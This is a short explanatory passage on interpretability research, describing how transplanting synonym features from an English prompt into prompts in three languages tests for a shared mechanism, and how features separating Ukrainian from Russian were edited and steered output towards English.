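Transferring features between prompts is a stronger test of a shared mechanism than checking whether their features overlap. Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for opposites in prompts in all three languages with features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in each prompt's language, which is evidence that the three prompts rely on a common mechanism. However, the new features had to be about six times as strong as normal.

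The same kind of test can show that a clear difference between prompts has little influence on the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found small sets of features that separate closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian. Editing these features at the last token did not account for the model's choice between the two languages, but edits at the same layer steered the output towards English in 76% of cases.
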